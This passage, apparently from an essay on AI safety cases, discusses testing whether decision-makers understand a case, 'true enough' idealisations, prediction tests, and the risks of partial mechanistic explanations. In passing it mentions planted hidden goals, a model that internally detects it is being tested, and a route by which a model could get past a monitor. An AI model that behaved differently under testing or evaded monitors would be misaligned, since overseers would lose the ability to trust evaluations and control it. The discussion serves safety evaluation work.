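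### Testing whether decision-makers understand the case

Even a good safety case is of little use if the person who signs it does not understand it. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is becoming more common, because companies are in a hurry and AI systems can now write documents that look coherent but that nobody has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker also make a written claim to understand the case well enough. To support that claim, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason through the argument, explain it in their own words, predict how a change would affect it, challenge it, and say how it would have to be revised.

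Nobody can understand every part of a frontier model's safety case, so the decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. A manager considering Claim A might not know how the auditors' tools were trained, which is acceptable if she needs only their measured error rates. If she does not know why the auditors think planted goals resemble natural ones, she has a serious gap, because the whole value of the detection rate depends on that resemblance. She can have someone explain the reasoning, give good reasons for trusting a colleague's judgement, or postpone the decision.

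Barrett and colleagues pay particular attention to idealisations, which are simplifications known not to be strictly true. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they ask whether an idealisation is "true enough" for the decision at hand. They examined four candidates from DeepMind's case, such as treating oversight of AI as equivalent to oversight of humans. They found that none was true enough, and three became defeaters.

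Mechanistic explanations contain many idealisations, and an idealisation can be accurate enough for one claim but not for another. For example, "the network adds with five waves" is accurate enough for a claim about how the finished addition network gets its answers, but ungrokking showed that it doesn't support a claim that the network will keep this method after further training. A safety case should therefore list what each idealisation leaves out and explain why the omission doesn't matter for the claim being made.

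In the prediction test, an expert introduces a change to the case, such as the company updating the model during deployment. The decision-maker says which claims would weaken, and somebody records the answer with a time stamp before revealing the expert's answer. This tests knowledge of the argument, so the decision-maker could pass without knowing what the model will do next. When the case relies on a mechanistic explanation, it would make sense to add a second test in which the researchers who produced the explanation predict the effect of an intervention they have not yet tried.

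No one has yet tried these tests on a decision-maker. Four people tried out the wider method over 12 weeks, mostly on RobotCorp, and found that writing the statements forced them to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. They also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. This is encouraging, but we don't yet know whether the method leads to safer decisions in a real company, where the person being tested may be the chief executive.

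### Does partial understanding help?

Researchers will not have a complete explanation of a frontier model any time soon, so anyone writing a safety case has to judge whether an incomplete explanation makes the case better or worse.

The argument for using a mechanistic explanation is that a critic needs to find only one mechanism that could cause the harm, whereas a developer has to rule out all of them to show that a model is safe. A critic who discovers that a model detects internally that it is being tested has weakened every claim based on that test, even without understanding the rest of the model. Similarly, an engineer who understands one route by which a model could get past a monitor can show that the monitor is inadequate.

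People who worry about false confidence reply that developers put explanations into safety cases to reassure somebody, and seldom seek them to prove their own claims wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they list false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. This confidence can do practical harm if it leads a developer to test less. Suppose a developer finds an explanation so convincing that it runs 100 tests instead of 1,000, and sees no failures. It can then rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%, whereas 1,000 tests without a failure would have ruled out rates above about 0.3%.

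Barrett and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call pathological coherence. A safety case can be very coherent because its writers rationalised the results afterwards or left out awkward facts. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the case became coherent only because someone narrowed the boundary of the system. Mechanistic explanations are especially open to this objection because researchers usually study one task in one model and leave out the tools, instructions and people around it.

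Each side seems to be right about a different use of explanations. An incomplete explanation that an experiment has confirmed should be enough to lower confidence in a safety case. It should raise confidence only in the mechanism it describes, and a developer should not test less because of it unless it shows why particular tests are unnecessary.

Researchers could measure whether real reviewers can keep to this. For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues propose a trial in which one group of code reviewers sees the AI agent's explanation of a change and another group doesn't, to compare how many faults each group catches. Researchers could run a similar trial on safety cases, giving both groups the same case with the same planted errors but only one group a mechanistic explanation of the model. If that group found fewer of the errors, the explanation would be making the review worse, even if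 it was entirely true.
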